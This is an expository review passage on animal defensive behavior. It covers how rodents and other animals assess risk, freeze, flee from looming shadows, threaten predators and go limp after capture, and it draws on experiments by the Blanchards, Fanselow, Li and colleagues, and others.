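Researchers disagree about what triggers risk assessment. The Blanchards think ambiguous threats do. In *Translating dynamic defense patterns from rodents to people* (2017), Caroline Blanchard links such threats to both risk assessment and anxiety. *Ethological Evaluation of the Effects of Social Defeat Stress in Mice* also attributes the stretched-attend posture to ambiguity, since mice often adopt it when they are unsure whether a threat is present or where it is.

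Fanselow's theory gives cautious exploration a fixed place on the continuum, and Hoffman and colleagues, who work in his tradition, treat it as part of the pre-encounter mode. In one of their tests, mice that had received ten shocks in a different chamber the day before initially explored a dark box more slowly than unshocked mice. According to *Non-mammalian models in behavioral neuroscience*, a lizard in an unfamiliar place flicks its tongue and licks the air to pick up chemical traces, and researchers have also classed this as pre-encounter defense.

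The two accounts often predict the same thing, because an animal in a place where predators might be, but where it has not found one, faces a threat that is both ambiguous and fairly low in imminence. The imminence account can also explain movement back down the continuum. When the rats in the burrow began to investigate, the cat was no longer in sight, so Fanselow could say that imminence had dropped back to the pre-encounter level.

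Animals sometimes investigate a predator they have already detected. Mice in the burrow examined a live cat within minutes of its arrival, and mice in the rat exposure test stretched toward a rat in full view. If stretching belonged only to the pre-encounter mode, these mice should have frozen instead. The same problem arises with the worms that fed with their bodies stretched out of a patch guarded by predators. Spangler and colleagues avoid this problem by placing risk assessment in both the pre-encounter and post-encounter modes. Before detection, an animal scans its surroundings, and after detection it turns its attention to one distant threat.

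These cases are awkward for the Blanchards as well, since a rat behind a screen is not ambiguous in the ordinary sense. The mouse can see what it is and where it is. The mouse may not know whether the rat can get through the mesh or means to attack, and that could reasonably count as ambiguity, but almost any threat leaves something unknown. If every remaining doubt counts, ambiguity explains investigation no better than a degree of imminence inferred from the behavior itself.

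McNaughton and Corr propose that risk assessment arises when an animal's tendencies to approach and to withdraw conflict and are about equally strong, as when a hungry rat smells both food and a cat. Investigating then gives the animal information that makes one tendency stronger than the other. They also hold that the threat has to be at an intermediate distance. If it is too close, the animal goes still, and if it is far away, risk assessment becomes part of planning and is not visible in the animal's behavior. An account that includes both conflict and distance fits the evidence better than one based on either alone.

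McNaughton and Corr also distinguish risk, where the odds are known, from ambiguity, where they are unknown. They expect risk assessment to stop once an animal's behavior has become habitual. The distinction suggests a way to test whether ambiguity or imminence drives risk assessment. Suppose a rat lives for weeks with random shocks at a steady rate. As it learns the rate, the danger stays the same but the ambiguity shrinks. The rat should make fewer and fewer stretched approaches if ambiguity drives risk assessment, but keep making them as long as the shocks continue if imminence does. Researchers could check this by filming rats in a closed economy.

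### How investigation ends

*Ethological Evaluation of the Effects of Social Defeat Stress in Mice* notes that defensive states use up energy, so an animal benefits from identifying a threat correctly and going back to what it was doing. According to Pearson and colleagues, an animal usually ends its risk assessment and returns to normal behavior if it judges the danger to be slight or distant. If it finds that a threat is imminent, it changes to a stronger defense, such as flight or freezing.

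McNaughton and Corr think that withdrawal is more common because animals give more weight to bad news than to good. An animal that withdraws when there is no danger misses a meal, but it may die if it approaches when the danger is real. Two animals with the same evidence could then act differently, depending on what each stood to lose or gain.

Investigation can end in renewed defense. In *Differential behavioral response to predator odor in neuropathic pain in mice*, mice without nerve injuries at first moved around more when they smelled fox urine, which the researchers interpreted as an attempt to locate a predator. The mice then moved less, which the researchers interpreted as fear. The smell stayed the same, so the change seems to have come from what the mice learned by investigating it, although movement alone is a crude measure of investigation or fear.

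Return to normal behavior is harder to interpret, because an animal can go back to feeding without having decided that it is safe. *Antipredator responses towards cat fur in wild brown rats* reports an experiment on wild rats in open-air enclosures with two feeding stations. The rats spent less time at a station with cat fur. Their time at the stations increased over the course of each night, though more slowly where there was cat fur, and also increased from one night to the next. The researchers suggest that the rats may have learned that the fur was harmless, that they may have become hungrier, or that the smell may have faded. Only the first would be risk assessment as the Blanchards describe it.

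*Are physiological and behavioural responses to stressors displayed concordantly* found that wild-caught rats given cat fur showed no clear change in activity over the whole night. They were less active in the first half of the night than in the second, which might mean that an initial caution wore off. The researchers combined time at the feeder, distance traveled, time in the nest box and top speed into one score, so a rat that avoided the fur but was otherwise active might not have stood out.

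An animal can also stay cautious about one activity after it has resumed others. *Housework or vigilance?* studied wild bilbies, rabbit-sized burrowing marsupials from Australia. After a feral cat visited a burrow, the bilbies kept using it, but for about five days they spent a smaller share of their time there maintaining it. Digging can attract a predator's attention and drown out the sound of its approach, so a bilby that digs less can keep using its burrow while listening for the cat.

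## Freezing after a threat is detected

A rat that detects a cat and has nowhere to run usually freezes. Of its defenses, freezing looks most like the halt in a stop-or-proceed rule, because the rat stops what it was doing and holds still, sometimes for many minutes. But a frozen rat is tense and alert, and it can leap away at once. Freezing is easy to misidentify from lack of movement alone.

### Telling freezing from other kinds of stillness

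Bolles and Collier (1976), in *The effect of predictive cues on freezing in rats*, counted a rat as frozen only if its body was still and it had stopped the small whisker and nose movements of sniffing. The rats usually froze while sitting, with a tense or rigid body and shallow breathing. A resting rat may sit in the same position, so posture alone does not distinguish freezing from resting. Many researchers now use a shorter definition, the absence of all movement except breathing.

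To score freezing by hand, an observer checks the animal every few seconds and calculates the percentage of checks at which it was frozen. In *Heightened Fear Memory Retention During Infancy*, one observer judged each rat every three seconds, and a second, who did not know how each rat had been treated, rescored about 30 percent of the data. Their scores correlated at 0.97. Automated methods count inactivity as freezing when it lasts longer than a set minimum. *Heterogeneity in threat extinction learning* used a minimum of two seconds and checked video recordings to avoid counting sleep as freezing.

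The minimum duration of stillness that counts as freezing matters because animals also stop briefly to attend to anything new. Yilmaz and Meister (2013), in *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli*, required a mouse to stay nearly still for at least two seconds, while *Visual spatial location influences selection of instinctive behaviours in mouse* required half a second. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Economic and social modulations of innate decision-making in mice*, treated pausing as separate from freezing. They showed foraging mice an expanding dark disc overhead and trained software to sort 3,862 trials by how the mice moved. The mice paused and then fled in 43 percent of trials, and froze in 6 percent. The two responses differed mainly in how long the mouse stayed still, so researchers who set a low minimum could report much more freezing from the same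 videos.

Tonic immobility, the limp stillness of a captured animal, is easier to tell apart from freezing. According to Woodruff, the animal stops responding, loses the reflex that turns it right side up, and stays still after the restraint ends. Freezing starts without any contact, and the animal can still react.

Heart rate is a less reliable sign of freezing. The heart often slows when an animal freezes, but Woodruff reports that a Virginia opossum's heart also slows when the animal feigns death.

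### How crouching became a measure of fear

In the 1960s, psychologists usually measured behavior by counting actions such as lever presses or line crossings, so a rat that sat still scored zero. Pearson and colleagues recount that a graduate student in the Blanchards' laboratory gave a rat one brief shock and reported that the pilot study had failed because the rat was still just sitting there 20 minutes later. The Blanchards decided that the sitting was the result, published it in 1969 under the name "crouching", and were calling it freezing by 1972.

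Rats crouched in the chamber where they had been shocked, but in a different chamber they crouched no more than rats that had never been shocked. The researchers took this as evidence that crouching measured fear, because an aftereffect of pain should have made the rats crouch in both chambers.

To test this, Bolles and Collier gave rats five half-second shocks, then watched each rat for 20 minutes in either the same box or a different one. In the first five minutes, the typical rat froze 80 percent of the time in the box where it had been shocked and 2 percent in the other. But the rats in the other box still froze somewhat more than unshocked rats, so some freezing might have come directly from the shock. The Blanchards' comparison was also flawed because they always used a wire-mesh arena as the safe place, and rats may freeze less in such an arena.

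Fanselow (1980), in *Conditional and Unconditional Components of Post-Shock Freezing*, separated the possibilities by testing rats either immediately or 24 hours after four shocks, in the same chamber or in a different one that supported freezing equally well. A direct effect of shock should wear off overnight, but a learned fear of the chamber should last. The table gives the average percentage of observations in which the rats were frozen, with four rats in each group.

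| Shock strength | Same chamber, immediately | Same chamber, next day | Different chamber, immediately | Different chamber, next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 milliamps | 29 | 32 | 14 | 3 |
| 1 milliamp | 41 | 63 | 10 | 21 |

Rats that received no shock froze in about 1 percent of observations or fewer. Waiting a day did not reduce freezing overall, and the rats given the stronger shock froze more after the delay. Fanselow therefore attributed the freezing in the different chamber to that chamber's resemblance to the first one. Only the rats given the weaker shock and tested in the different chamber froze less after the delay, but their scores varied widely. Each group had only four rats, so the experiment is better evidence that learned fear accounts for most of the freezing than that shock itself contributes nothing.

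Freezing became the standard measure for practical reasons as well. A single shock can produce it, stronger shocks produce more of it, and observers agree on when it occurs. Pearson and colleagues searched PubMed and found about 2,000 articles that used it. Its weakness is that a frightened rat may run for its nest instead and score zero for freezing. Breeding may matter too, since wild rodents tend to flee where laboratory rats freeze, according to *Efficacy of Chronic Antidepressant Treatments in a New Model of Extreme Anxiety*.

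### What an animal gains by freezing

Researchers have proposed that freezing hides an animal from predators, gives it time to gather information, and prepares it to act. Freezing could do all three, but the evidence is stronger for some of these benefits than for others.

Of the explanations for freezing, hiding has the most direct support. Fanselow cites laboratory work that S. M. Hirsch presented in 1977, in which cats were much less likely to attack a small motionless rodent than a moving one. Yilmaz and Meister suggest that freezing works especially well against hawks and owls, which can find a mouse only by sight or sound. A still mouse does not stand out against the ground or rustle. *The neural circuits of innate fear* reports that laboratory mice seem to freeze more in response to a shadow overhead than to a predator's odor, and this would explain why. But an odor is also weaker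 evidence that a predator is close, so the difference could reflect how imminent the threat is rather than how the predator hunts.

Freezing may also help an animal to judge the threat. Evans, Stempel and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour*, write that most animals stop what they are doing and freeze as soon as they detect a threat, which lets them estimate how dangerous it is and weigh that against what they would lose by fleeing. Li and colleagues label the pause before flight "assessment" for the same reason. However, a pause does not prove that the animal is assessing anything, because it could just be taking longer to react. A frozen animal that isn't sniffing or turning its head can also learn only from what it hears and what is already in view.

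The main evidence that freezing prepares an animal to move is that frightened rats startle more strongly, as Judson Brown and two colleagues reported in 1951. Fanselow used this result to argue against the idea that freezing exists to cancel out the jumping that a shock causes, since a rat suppressing its movements should startle less. The result shows that fear prepares the body for action, but not that holding still does. Stillness may instead help by letting the animal choose when to escape. Evans and colleagues point out that motionless prey may already have committed to escape and be waiting until a striking predator can no longer change course.

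### Freezing and fleeing depend on the surroundings

Rodents generally flee from a predator when they have a way out and freeze when they don't. Evans and colleagues report that animals switch from mainly escaping to mainly freezing if they know a refuge is missing, blocked or too far away. This helps explain why rats freeze in a small conditioning chamber, whereas in the foraging experiment with the model owl, every rat that received a shock ran to its nest.

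The shape of the space can also affect freezing when there is no exit. Bolles and Collier tested rats in two inescapable boxes, one 76 centimeters long and 20 wide and the other nearly square. The rats ran back and forth much more in the long box and froze less. Bolles and Collier suggested that a long space encourages running, which then competes with freezing. The boxes also differed in color, noise and floor spacing, so the researchers could not be certain that shape was responsible.

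*The ecology of human fear* proposes that flight is more likely when an animal can control what happens, and immobility when it cannot. The rats' behavior in the long box is hard to square with this account, because running gave them no more control than freezing did. They may have responded to what is usually an escape route without knowing whether it led anywhere. Surroundings can also favor a third response. Fanselow notes that a rat shocked by an object it can see will bury the object if it has bedding to push around.

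### A sweeping shadow and an expanding one

The threat's movement also affects whether an animal freezes or flees. Yilmaz and Meister put mice in a box with a nest in one corner and a screen overhead. When a mouse reached the middle, a black disc appeared directly above it and grew from 2 to 20 degrees of its field of view in a quarter of a second, as the outline of a diving bird might. The expansion repeated 15 times. Most of the ten mice ran to the nest, and three of them started before the disc reached full size. The rest froze, often until the display ended.

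The mice fled rapidly only when a dark edge moved outward above them. A white disc that expanded, a white disc that shrank and a dark disc that dimmed without growing never made a mouse flee within a second, and the same black disc on a screen below the floor had no effect.

*Vision Guides Selection of Freeze or Flight Defense Strategies in Mice* (2016) found that mice froze when a small disc moved overhead without growing, imitating a predator cruising past. *Different coding characteristics between flight and freezing in dorsal periaqueductal gray* later compared this sweeping disc with an expanding one, using 30 video recordings of each. The sweeping disc mainly caused freezing, while the expanding disc mainly caused flight. Freezing also tended to start sooner, at about 1.2 seconds compared with 1.4 for flight.

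The predatory imminence continuum predicts these responses. A bird flying past may not have noticed the mouse, so the mouse does better by not drawing attention to itself. A bird that appears to grow larger overhead is probably attacking, and hiding is no longer enough. But the two displays also differ in size and direction of movement, so a mouse could respond correctly to each without estimating how close it is to capture.

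Neither the display nor the arena fully determines the defense. In *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli*, mice in an open field saw an expanding disc and either ran and then froze, or froze immediately. Freezing can therefore follow flight as well as precede it. The mice that Yilmaz and Meister tested at Harvard fled from the disc every time, while some of those they tested at Caltech froze. The researchers suspect that housing conditions affected the animals.

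### The costs of freezing

Freezing is a behavior that needs a trigger. Bolles and Collier's unshocked rats froze only 0.2 percent of the time. A frightened rat is also under physiological stress. Bolles and Collier cite a 1966 experiment in which rats that stayed where they had been shocked still had raised levels of corticosterone, a stress hormone, an hour later, while rats that returned to their home cages had normal levels.

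A frozen animal cannot eat, drink or look for a better hiding place, and it can lose a lot of time this way. Bolles and Collier report that rats shocked every 15 minutes froze for 77 percent of the time between shocks. Freezing did not protect them, since a shock through the floor reaches a still rat as easily as a moving one. Fanselow describes related experiments in which rewarding or punishing freezing affected it only by changing when the shocks came. Freezing therefore does not seem to depend on rats learning that it helps them in their current situation.

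Freezing can also prevent a better response. In *The Basolateral Amygdala Is Essential for Rapid Escape*, rats could avoid a shock by moving to a neighboring compartment before a tone ended. The shortest tones lasted one second, and the rats that escaped most successfully also froze less. Part of that relationship is unavoidable, because a rat cannot freeze and cross to the other compartment at the same time. Still, it illustrates the disadvantage of freezing when there is a safe place to go and little time to get there.

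For the same reason, freezing is least useful once a predator has located its prey and is coming for it. Yilmaz and Meister suggest that escape may work better when a predator is close enough to smell the mouse, since staying still does not hide a scent. Freezing might still help a little at that stage, because Hirsch's cats were less likely to attack prey that did not move, but it is unlikely to help much once an attack has begun. Pearson and colleagues report that when a rat cannot escape and the predator keeps coming, the rat stops freezing and begins to threaten it.

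## When animals flee, threaten or attack

As a predator approaches, an animal with an escape route has to decide when to run. A cornered animal may threaten or attack the predator, or go limp once seized.

### The economics of running away

According to Evans and colleagues, the biologists Ronald Ydenberg and Lawrence Dill stressed in 1986 that prey do not always run as soon as they notice a predator, contrary to what researchers had tended to assume. An animal that runs from a feeding place loses food, and perhaps a chance to mate, even if the predator was never going to attack.

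In the economic account of escape, an animal weighs the risk of injury or death from staying, which rises as the predator approaches, against whatever it would give up by running. It should stay while the loss from running is greater than the risk of staying, and run when the two are equal. The distance between predator and prey at that moment is the flight-initiation distance.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. A rabbit is feeding 10 meters from its burrow and can run at 5 meters a second, so it needs 2 seconds to get home. A fox walks toward it at 2 meters a second. The rabbit's head start, *h*, is the time the fox needs to reach the rabbit minus the time the rabbit needs to reach its burrow. Suppose that a rabbit with no head start is certain to die, and that each extra second halves the risk. Suppose also that dying costs the rabbit as much as losing 1,280 mouthfuls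 of food, and that running home costs it 10 mouthfuls. It should run when

1,280 × (½)ʰ = 10

This gives a head start of 7 seconds. The rabbit also needs 2 seconds to get home, so it should run when the fox is 9 seconds, or 18 meters, away. The table changes one condition at a time.

| Situation | Head start at which the costs are equal | Flight-initiation distance |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 7 s | 18 m |
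| The rabbit is hungry, so the food is worth four times as much | 5 s | 14 m |
| The burrow is 20 m away | 7 s | 22 m |
| The fox approaches at 4 m a second | 7 s | 36 m |

A hungry rabbit has more to lose by leaving its food, so it waits longer to flee. It runs sooner when its burrow is far away or the fox is fast, because staying is then more dangerous. Natural selection could favor animals whose habits come close to the best timing, so the rabbit does not have to calculate it.

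A hungry rabbit lets a fox come four meters nearer than a well-fed rabbit does before it runs, even though both have the same chance of being killed at any given distance. An animal's position on the predatory imminence continuum therefore cannot by itself predict when it will run, because the value of what it would leave behind also matters.

Hunger makes some animals slower to escape. Evans and colleagues report that crayfish that have gone without food make fewer escape tail flips when a shadow sweeps overhead. Hungry zebrafish larvae are also less likely to escape, apparently because hunger changes how they see. It recruits cells tuned to small objects in the part of the brain that processes approaching objects, so more of what the fish sees registers as possible food. Hunger may therefore reduce the danger the fish perceives as well as increase what it loses by leaving, and an experiment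 that measures only when the fish flees cannot separate the two effects.

Evans and colleagues report that field studies generally support the economic account. The gazelles that let a lion come closer than they let a cheetah also fit it. But the same conditions in the wild can make staying riskier for one species and safer for another. Fendt, Parsons and colleagues, in *Context and trade-offs characterize real-world threat detection systems*, describe oldfield mice and wood mice that respond more to signs of predators under a full moon, when predators can see them best. But tammar wallabies spend more time foraging in moonlight, probably because they can see predators coming.

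Fendt and colleagues also point out that field researchers seldom know how hungry or healthy a wild animal is, or what it has been through before. Researchers therefore don't know how much the animal risks by staying or loses by fleeing, so it is hard to test whether it runs exactly when the two are equal. It is easier to test whether flight-initiation distance shifts in the predicted direction when one condition changes.

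### Where animals run

The direction of escape also depends on the threat. Evans and colleagues describe frogs that jump away from a snake but toward a bat, passing under its flight path. Birds, deer, fish and frogs sometimes flee straight away from a threat and sometimes at an angle. Fleeing at an angle may let them keep watching a slow predator or make them harder for a fast one to catch.

The position of a refuge can affect where an animal flees more than the position of the threat. When Li and colleagues showed foraging mice an expanding dark disc between them and their nest, the mice ran toward the nest even though this took them toward the disc. A simple reflex to move away from danger would not explain this.

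Some escapes are close to reflexes. A startled fish bends its body into a C and darts off. A large nerve cell, the Mauthner cell, triggers this movement within milliseconds of receiving signals from the fish's hair cells, which detect sound and vibration. This leaves the fish little time to weigh the disadvantages of fleeing.

### Looming

To run at the right moment, an animal has to judge how soon the predator will arrive. It can get this from the size of the predator's image in its eye, which grows as the predator approaches. Researchers call this growth looming. An object of width *w* at distance *d* fills an angle of

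θ = 2 arctan(*w* ÷ 2*d*)

A hawk with a wingspan of one meter fills 5.7 degrees of a mouse's view when it is 10 meters away. If the hawk dives toward the mouse at 10 meters a second, its image fills 11.4 degrees half a second later and 22.6 degrees a quarter of a second after that. The image takes less and less time to double in size.

An animal cannot judge a bird's distance from the size of its image alone. A hawk 10 meters away fills about 5.7 degrees of the animal's view, but so does a small bird with a 20-centimeter wingspan 2 meters away. Dividing the angle by the speed at which it is growing gives approximately the time left before contact. The hawk's image is growing by about 5.7 degrees a second, so the hawk is about one second away. An animal could use this ratio without knowing the bird's size, distance or speed.

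Evans and colleagues report that many species, from insects to mammals, have cells in their visual systems that respond to dark, expanding shapes. Even human infants react defensively to such shapes. The expanding discs that researchers use in the laboratory only approximate an attack. Li and colleagues' disc grew at a steady 40 degrees a second and stopped at 20 degrees, whereas the image of a real hawk would grow faster and faster until the hawk struck.

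### A threshold for escape

In 2018, researchers used looming discs to study how a mouse decides to run. Mice explored an arena with a shelter while dark discs expanded above them, five in a row. The researchers varied the contrast between the disc and its background, from faint to almost black. With fainter discs, the mice ran to the shelter less often, took longer to start and ran more slowly.

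The researchers explained these results with a model in which the brain adds up noisy evidence of a threat, and the mouse runs when the total reaches a threshold. A dark disc supplies strong evidence, so the total reaches the threshold quickly on nearly every trial. A faint disc supplies weak evidence, so the total rises slowly and may never reach it. Because the evidence is noisy, the same mouse can run from a faint disc on one trial and ignore it on the next. The model accounts for both the probability of escape and the reaction time.

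In Fanselow's car analogy, the threshold corresponds to the point where the gear changes, and the mouse's running speed, which rises with the strength of the threat, corresponds to the engine speed.

The researchers linked the model to two areas of the midbrain. Activity in the superior colliculus, which receives signals from the eyes, reflected how strong the threat was. Neurons in the dorsal periaqueductal gray, which receives signals from the superior colliculus, were active specifically when the mice escaped. The connection between the two areas is weak and unreliable, so only strong, sustained activity in the superior colliculus gets through to the periaqueductal gray. This would produce a threshold without a separate brain area to compare the evidence with a limit.

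When the researchers silenced the periaqueductal gray with a drug, the mice froze instead of running, so they evidently still detected the threat but had lost one way of responding to it. Silencing the amygdala in four mice did not change how often they escaped, although they ran more slowly. Damage to the amygdala had a much larger effect on the rats that foraged near a robot, but the species and tasks differed. Four mice are also too few to settle what the amygdala contributes.

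Changing the activity of other neurons can make escape more or less likely. Mice in *Flexible inhibitory control of visually evoked defensive behavior* ran from a faint disc 37 percent of the time on average, and 82 percent of the time when the researchers suppressed inhibitory neurons in the ventral lateral geniculate nucleus, another area that processes visual signals. During suppression, the mice also spent more time in the shelter and ran there more often when no disc had appeared. Stempel, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Tonically active GABAergic neurons in the dorsal periaqueductal gray control instinctive escape*, found that constantly active inhibitory neurons within the periaqueductal gray also help to control escape.

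Experience can also make an animal escape more or less readily. In the 2018 experiments, mice that had repeatedly seen high-contrast discs reduced the time they spent in the area where the discs appeared from 35 to 5 percent and became more likely to run for the shelter unprompted. The mice that Li and colleagues tested responded less and less within their first ten trials. Evans and colleagues suggest that whether an animal becomes more or less sensitive depends on how dangerous the threat first seems and how often it appears. In *Prefrontal control of superior colliculus modulates innate escape behavior following adversity*, mice that had received an inescapable shock still kept a greater distance from a threat long afterward.

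An animal can respond to a threat that is below its threshold for flight. In one experiment, goldfish responded to faint looming shapes with slight alarm movements. As contrast increased, they became much more likely to make the fast C-shaped escape, and they started it sooner. A slight movement takes little effort, so weak evidence of danger may be enough to justify it.

### What reward and rank do to the threshold

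Li and colleagues (2026) tested how reward and danger together affect the decision. Each mouse left its nest and walked down a one-meter corridor toward a spout. When it came within 20 centimeters of the spout, a dark disc expanded ten times overhead. Depending on the group, the spout gave nothing, water or sugar water, and the disc had low (20 percent) or high (99 percent) contrast. The mice were not thirsty, so the sugar water was a treat.

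Across all the experiments, the mice ran immediately in 12 percent of trials and showed no defensive response in 39 percent. In most of the others, they paused before running. During a mouse's first few trials, its response depended on the disc's contrast, but the reward made no clear difference. Once the mice were used to the disc, those that saw the low-contrast disc defended themselves less when the reward was better, as the economic account predicts. But with the high-contrast disc, a better reward made the mice more likely to run immediately.

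Li and colleagues think that a valuable reward also makes a mouse more vigilant, since predators may be waiting where the food is good. The mice with better rewards did approach the spout more slowly under high threat, waited longer between visits and reacted sooner. To test whether this could account for the results, the researchers built a model of the decision:

change in evidence = β*s* − *r* − α*x* + noise

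*x* is the evidence for escape so far, and *s* is the size of the disc relative to its maximum. The strength of the threat, β, increases the evidence, while the value of the reward, *r*, reduces it. Evidence also leaks away at a rate α, which the researchers estimated at 1.78. The mouse runs when *x* reaches 0.71. If the disc stayed at full size and the noise averaged out, the evidence would settle at (β − *r*) ÷ α. The table gives this value, calculated from the researchers' estimates.

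| Contrast and reward | β | *r* | Where the evidence would settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, none | 1.00 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Low, water | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Low, sugar water | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| High, none | 1.44 | 0 | 0.81 |
| High, water | 1.80 | 0.08 | 0.97 |
| High, sugar water | 2.55 | 0.25 | 1.29 |

With a faint disc, the evidence settles below the threshold of 0.71, so the mouse runs only if noise pushes the evidence over it, and a better reward makes that less likely. With a dark disc, the evidence settles above the threshold, and a better reward raises it further. In the model, an escape counts as immediate if the evidence reaches the threshold during the disc's first expansion, and as an escape after assessment if it takes longer. A mouse that pauses before running may therefore be making the same decision as one that runs at once, but more slowly.

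The model does not show that vigilance caused the reversal. The researchers estimated β separately for each reward under high threat, so its fitted value could rise with the reward for any reason. Each group also had only 8 to 13 mice, all male.

The researchers also compared dominant and subordinate mice, ranking them by which one forced the other to back out of a narrow tube. When the mice foraged alone, dominant ones ran sooner, faster and farther than subordinate ones, spent less time near the water and took longer to get used to the disc. In the Blanchards' burrows, by contrast, dominant male rats returned to normal sooner after seeing a cat. Perhaps a dominant mouse has less to lose by leaving the water because it can usually drink when it likes. Consistent with this, the model fitted the dominant mice best with a lower value for the reward.

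Another result fits the economic account less well. When Li and colleagues showed mice the disc from 35, 55 or 75 centimeters away, the mice ran less often, later and more slowly the farther away it was. But the distance to safety made no significant difference, even when barriers made the route home longer. Li and colleagues suggest that an attack from above is too urgent for a mouse to take its refuge into account. Alternatively, the corridor may have been too short for the extra running time to matter. Similarly, in an experiment with a round arena and a single underground shelter, mice started running about a fifth of a second after a disc appeared, wherever they were.

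### Threat and attack

The Blanchards studied wild rats that could not escape an approaching experimenter. The rats froze while the person was far away. As the distance shrank, they began to cry out and jump, and then leapt at the experimenter. According to Pearson and colleagues, a rat threatens a predator by crying out audibly, standing upright and displaying its weapons. It bites or makes a jump attack when the predator touches it or comes within about half a meter.

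This order makes sense if each defense is more dangerous for the rat than the one before. Crying out would give away a hidden rat, but it adds little danger once the predator has found the rat, and it may make the predator hesitate. Attacking brings the rat within reach of a much larger animal, so it is worth the risk only when contact is almost certain anyway.

Other animals threaten before they fight. Woodruff reports that a Virginia opossum bares its teeth, hisses and growls when a possible predator comes within about two meters. An eastern hognose snake raises its head, flattens its neck so that it looks like a viper, and hisses. It may strike if the predator keeps coming. Woodruff classes all these responses, and the cries and leaps of wild rats, as circa-strike defense. Fanselow's narrower definition would exclude an opossum growling at a dog two meters away.

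The evidence for a threshold comes from flight, but threat and attack may work in a similar way. According to the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, where Evans worked, the researchers suggested that the periaqueductal gray could control the decision to fight an opponent the way it controls escape. If so, an animal could have several thresholds along the same scale, and its surroundings would determine which responses are available. The disc experiments did not test this.

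### Wild rats and tame ones

Laboratory rats are poor subjects for studying threat and attack because domestication has made them less defensive. The Blanchards compared them with wild rats, some trapped in the wild and some born in a laboratory. The two wild groups behaved alike, and both were more defensive than laboratory rats toward people and other rats. The difference must therefore be mostly inherited rather than a result of growing up in a laboratory.

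Blanchard, Popova and colleagues (1994), in *Defensive reactions of “wild‐type” and “Domesticated” wild rats to approach and contact*, tested two lines of rats descended from wild ones. For 35 generations, breeders had selected one line for strong threats and attacks when people approached or touched the rats, and the other, tame line for weak ones. The tame rats avoided an approaching person less, ran away more slowly, and startled less at a handclap or a touch on the back. They also cried out less and boxed less with their forepaws when researchers touched their whiskers or presented an anesthetized rat.

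The breeders selected rats based only on threat and attack toward people, yet flight, startle and responses to another rat also changed. This suggests that the defenses share some inherited control, as they would if a single estimate of danger influenced all of them. But tame rats might also be less reactive in general, and the tests of defense cannot rule that out.

Most experiments on the continuum use laboratory rats and mice, so they probably underestimate how readily wild animals run, threaten and bite. Wild and laboratory animals may switch between defenses in the same order but at different distances from a threat.

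### Tonic immobility after capture

Woodruff distinguishes tonic immobility from death feigning, a longer display that ends in the same limp stillness. A hognose snake feigning death writhes, sometimes bites itself, defecates, and turns on its back with its mouth open and tongue out before it goes still.

He argues that the stillness protects the animal but the rest of the display does not. In experiments with opossums, only the final immobility deterred dogs from attacking. In the only published account he found of a predator's response to a hognose snake's display, a kingsnake ate the hognose without hesitating.

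Stillness may help prey even after a predator has caught it and recognized it as food, because the predator may put it down to pursue another animal. In one case from the study of captive ducks and foxes, a fox seized a mallard, which went limp. The fox carried it about 15 meters, laid it down and set off toward a second mallard. The first bird tried to escape, and the fox caught it again. The same thing happened once more, but this time the fox hesitated and then went for the second bird, while the first escaped to a pond.

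All the ducks that the foxes caught went still, so nobody knows how many would have survived by struggling. Several ducks were also in the pen with the foxes, and a fox with only one duck in sight would have less reason to put it down.

The mallard's escape also depended on when it started to move. Woodruff argues that tonic immobility begins as a reflex, but an animal comes out of it in response to what it perceives. The mallard moved each time the fox had turned toward the other bird.

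## What switches an animal from freezing to flight

An expanding disc looks like an attack, so it makes sense that a mouse would run from it. But a signal for shock usually makes a rat or mouse freeze. In Fanselow's theory, the signal corresponds to detecting a predator and the shock to its bite, so only the shock or something like it should make the animal leap and run.

In the 2010s, two laboratories reported that rodents seemed to have learned to flee from a sound. Much of the evidence on how rodents switch from freezing to flight comes from the debate over what those animals had learned.

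### Tones, white noise and darting

In 2015, Gruene and colleagues reported that some rats, mostly females, ran quickly across the chamber when they heard a tone that came before a shock. The researchers called this darting. Two years later, Jonathan Fadok and colleagues produced flight more reliably in mice. *When Silence Breaks* (Matarazzo di Licosa, Moro and colleagues, 2025) describes their procedure. The mice heard ten seconds of a pure tone, then ten seconds of white noise (a hiss containing many frequencies at once), and then got a one-second shock. After two days of this, they froze during the tone and ran and jumped during the noise. They fled only in the chamber where they had been shocked, and they soon stopped fleeing once the sounds came without shocks.

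Both teams called the flight a conditional response because it increased with more pairings and faded when the shocks stopped. If they were right, researchers who measured only freezing had been scoring some frightened animals as unafraid. Gruene and colleagues also suggested that freezing and darting compete as responses to the same level of threat, whereas on the predatory imminence continuum, freezing and this kind of flight belong to different levels.

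Flight can increase and fade in this way even if the animal hasn't learned to link the sound with shock. A series of shocks may make an animal more easily startled by any sound, and any sound becomes less startling with repetition. Trott, Hoffman and colleagues (2022), working in Fanselow's laboratory, pointed out in *Conditional and unconditional components of aversively motivated freezing, flight and darting* that neither team had included the control groups needed to rule this out. They ran four experiments on 120 mice to add those controls.

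### Mice that fled from an unfamiliar noise

One group in the first experiment went through almost the same procedure as Fadok's mice and behaved almost the same way. Another group heard only a 20-second tone before each shock. On the test day, these mice heard the tone followed by white noise, which was new to them, and fled from the noise at least as vigorously as the mice that had heard it before every shock.

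In the second experiment, some mice received ten shocks in silence over two days, some received ten shocks that each followed white noise, and some spent the same time in the chamber without shocks. The researchers then played the noise to all of them in that chamber. The mice shocked in silence had the most vigorous bursts of movement. Those that had learned to expect a shock after the noise froze more and had weaker bursts. The unshocked mice moved least, although they gradually began to freeze as the noise repeated, which suggests that white noise alone is mildly unpleasant to mice.

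Pairing the noise with shock had therefore weakened the flight it was supposed to teach, partly because the paired mice had heard the noise ten times before the test. In the fourth experiment, mice that heard the noise ten times and then received shocks in silence darted less at the test than mice that had never heard it. The paired mice had also learned to freeze at the noise, and freezing probably competed with flight.

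The timing of the darts also suggests that the onset of the sound startled the mice. Across the four experiments, mice that had received shocks made 408 darts during the test sounds, 230 in the first three seconds and 178 in the remaining seven. This is about 77 darts a second at the start and 25 a second afterward, and the early darts were faster. A quick learned response should instead come shortly before the expected shock. The noise was only 75 decibels, while startle experiments typically use 98 to 120, so Trott and colleagues suggest that fear lowers the level at which a sound startles a mouse.

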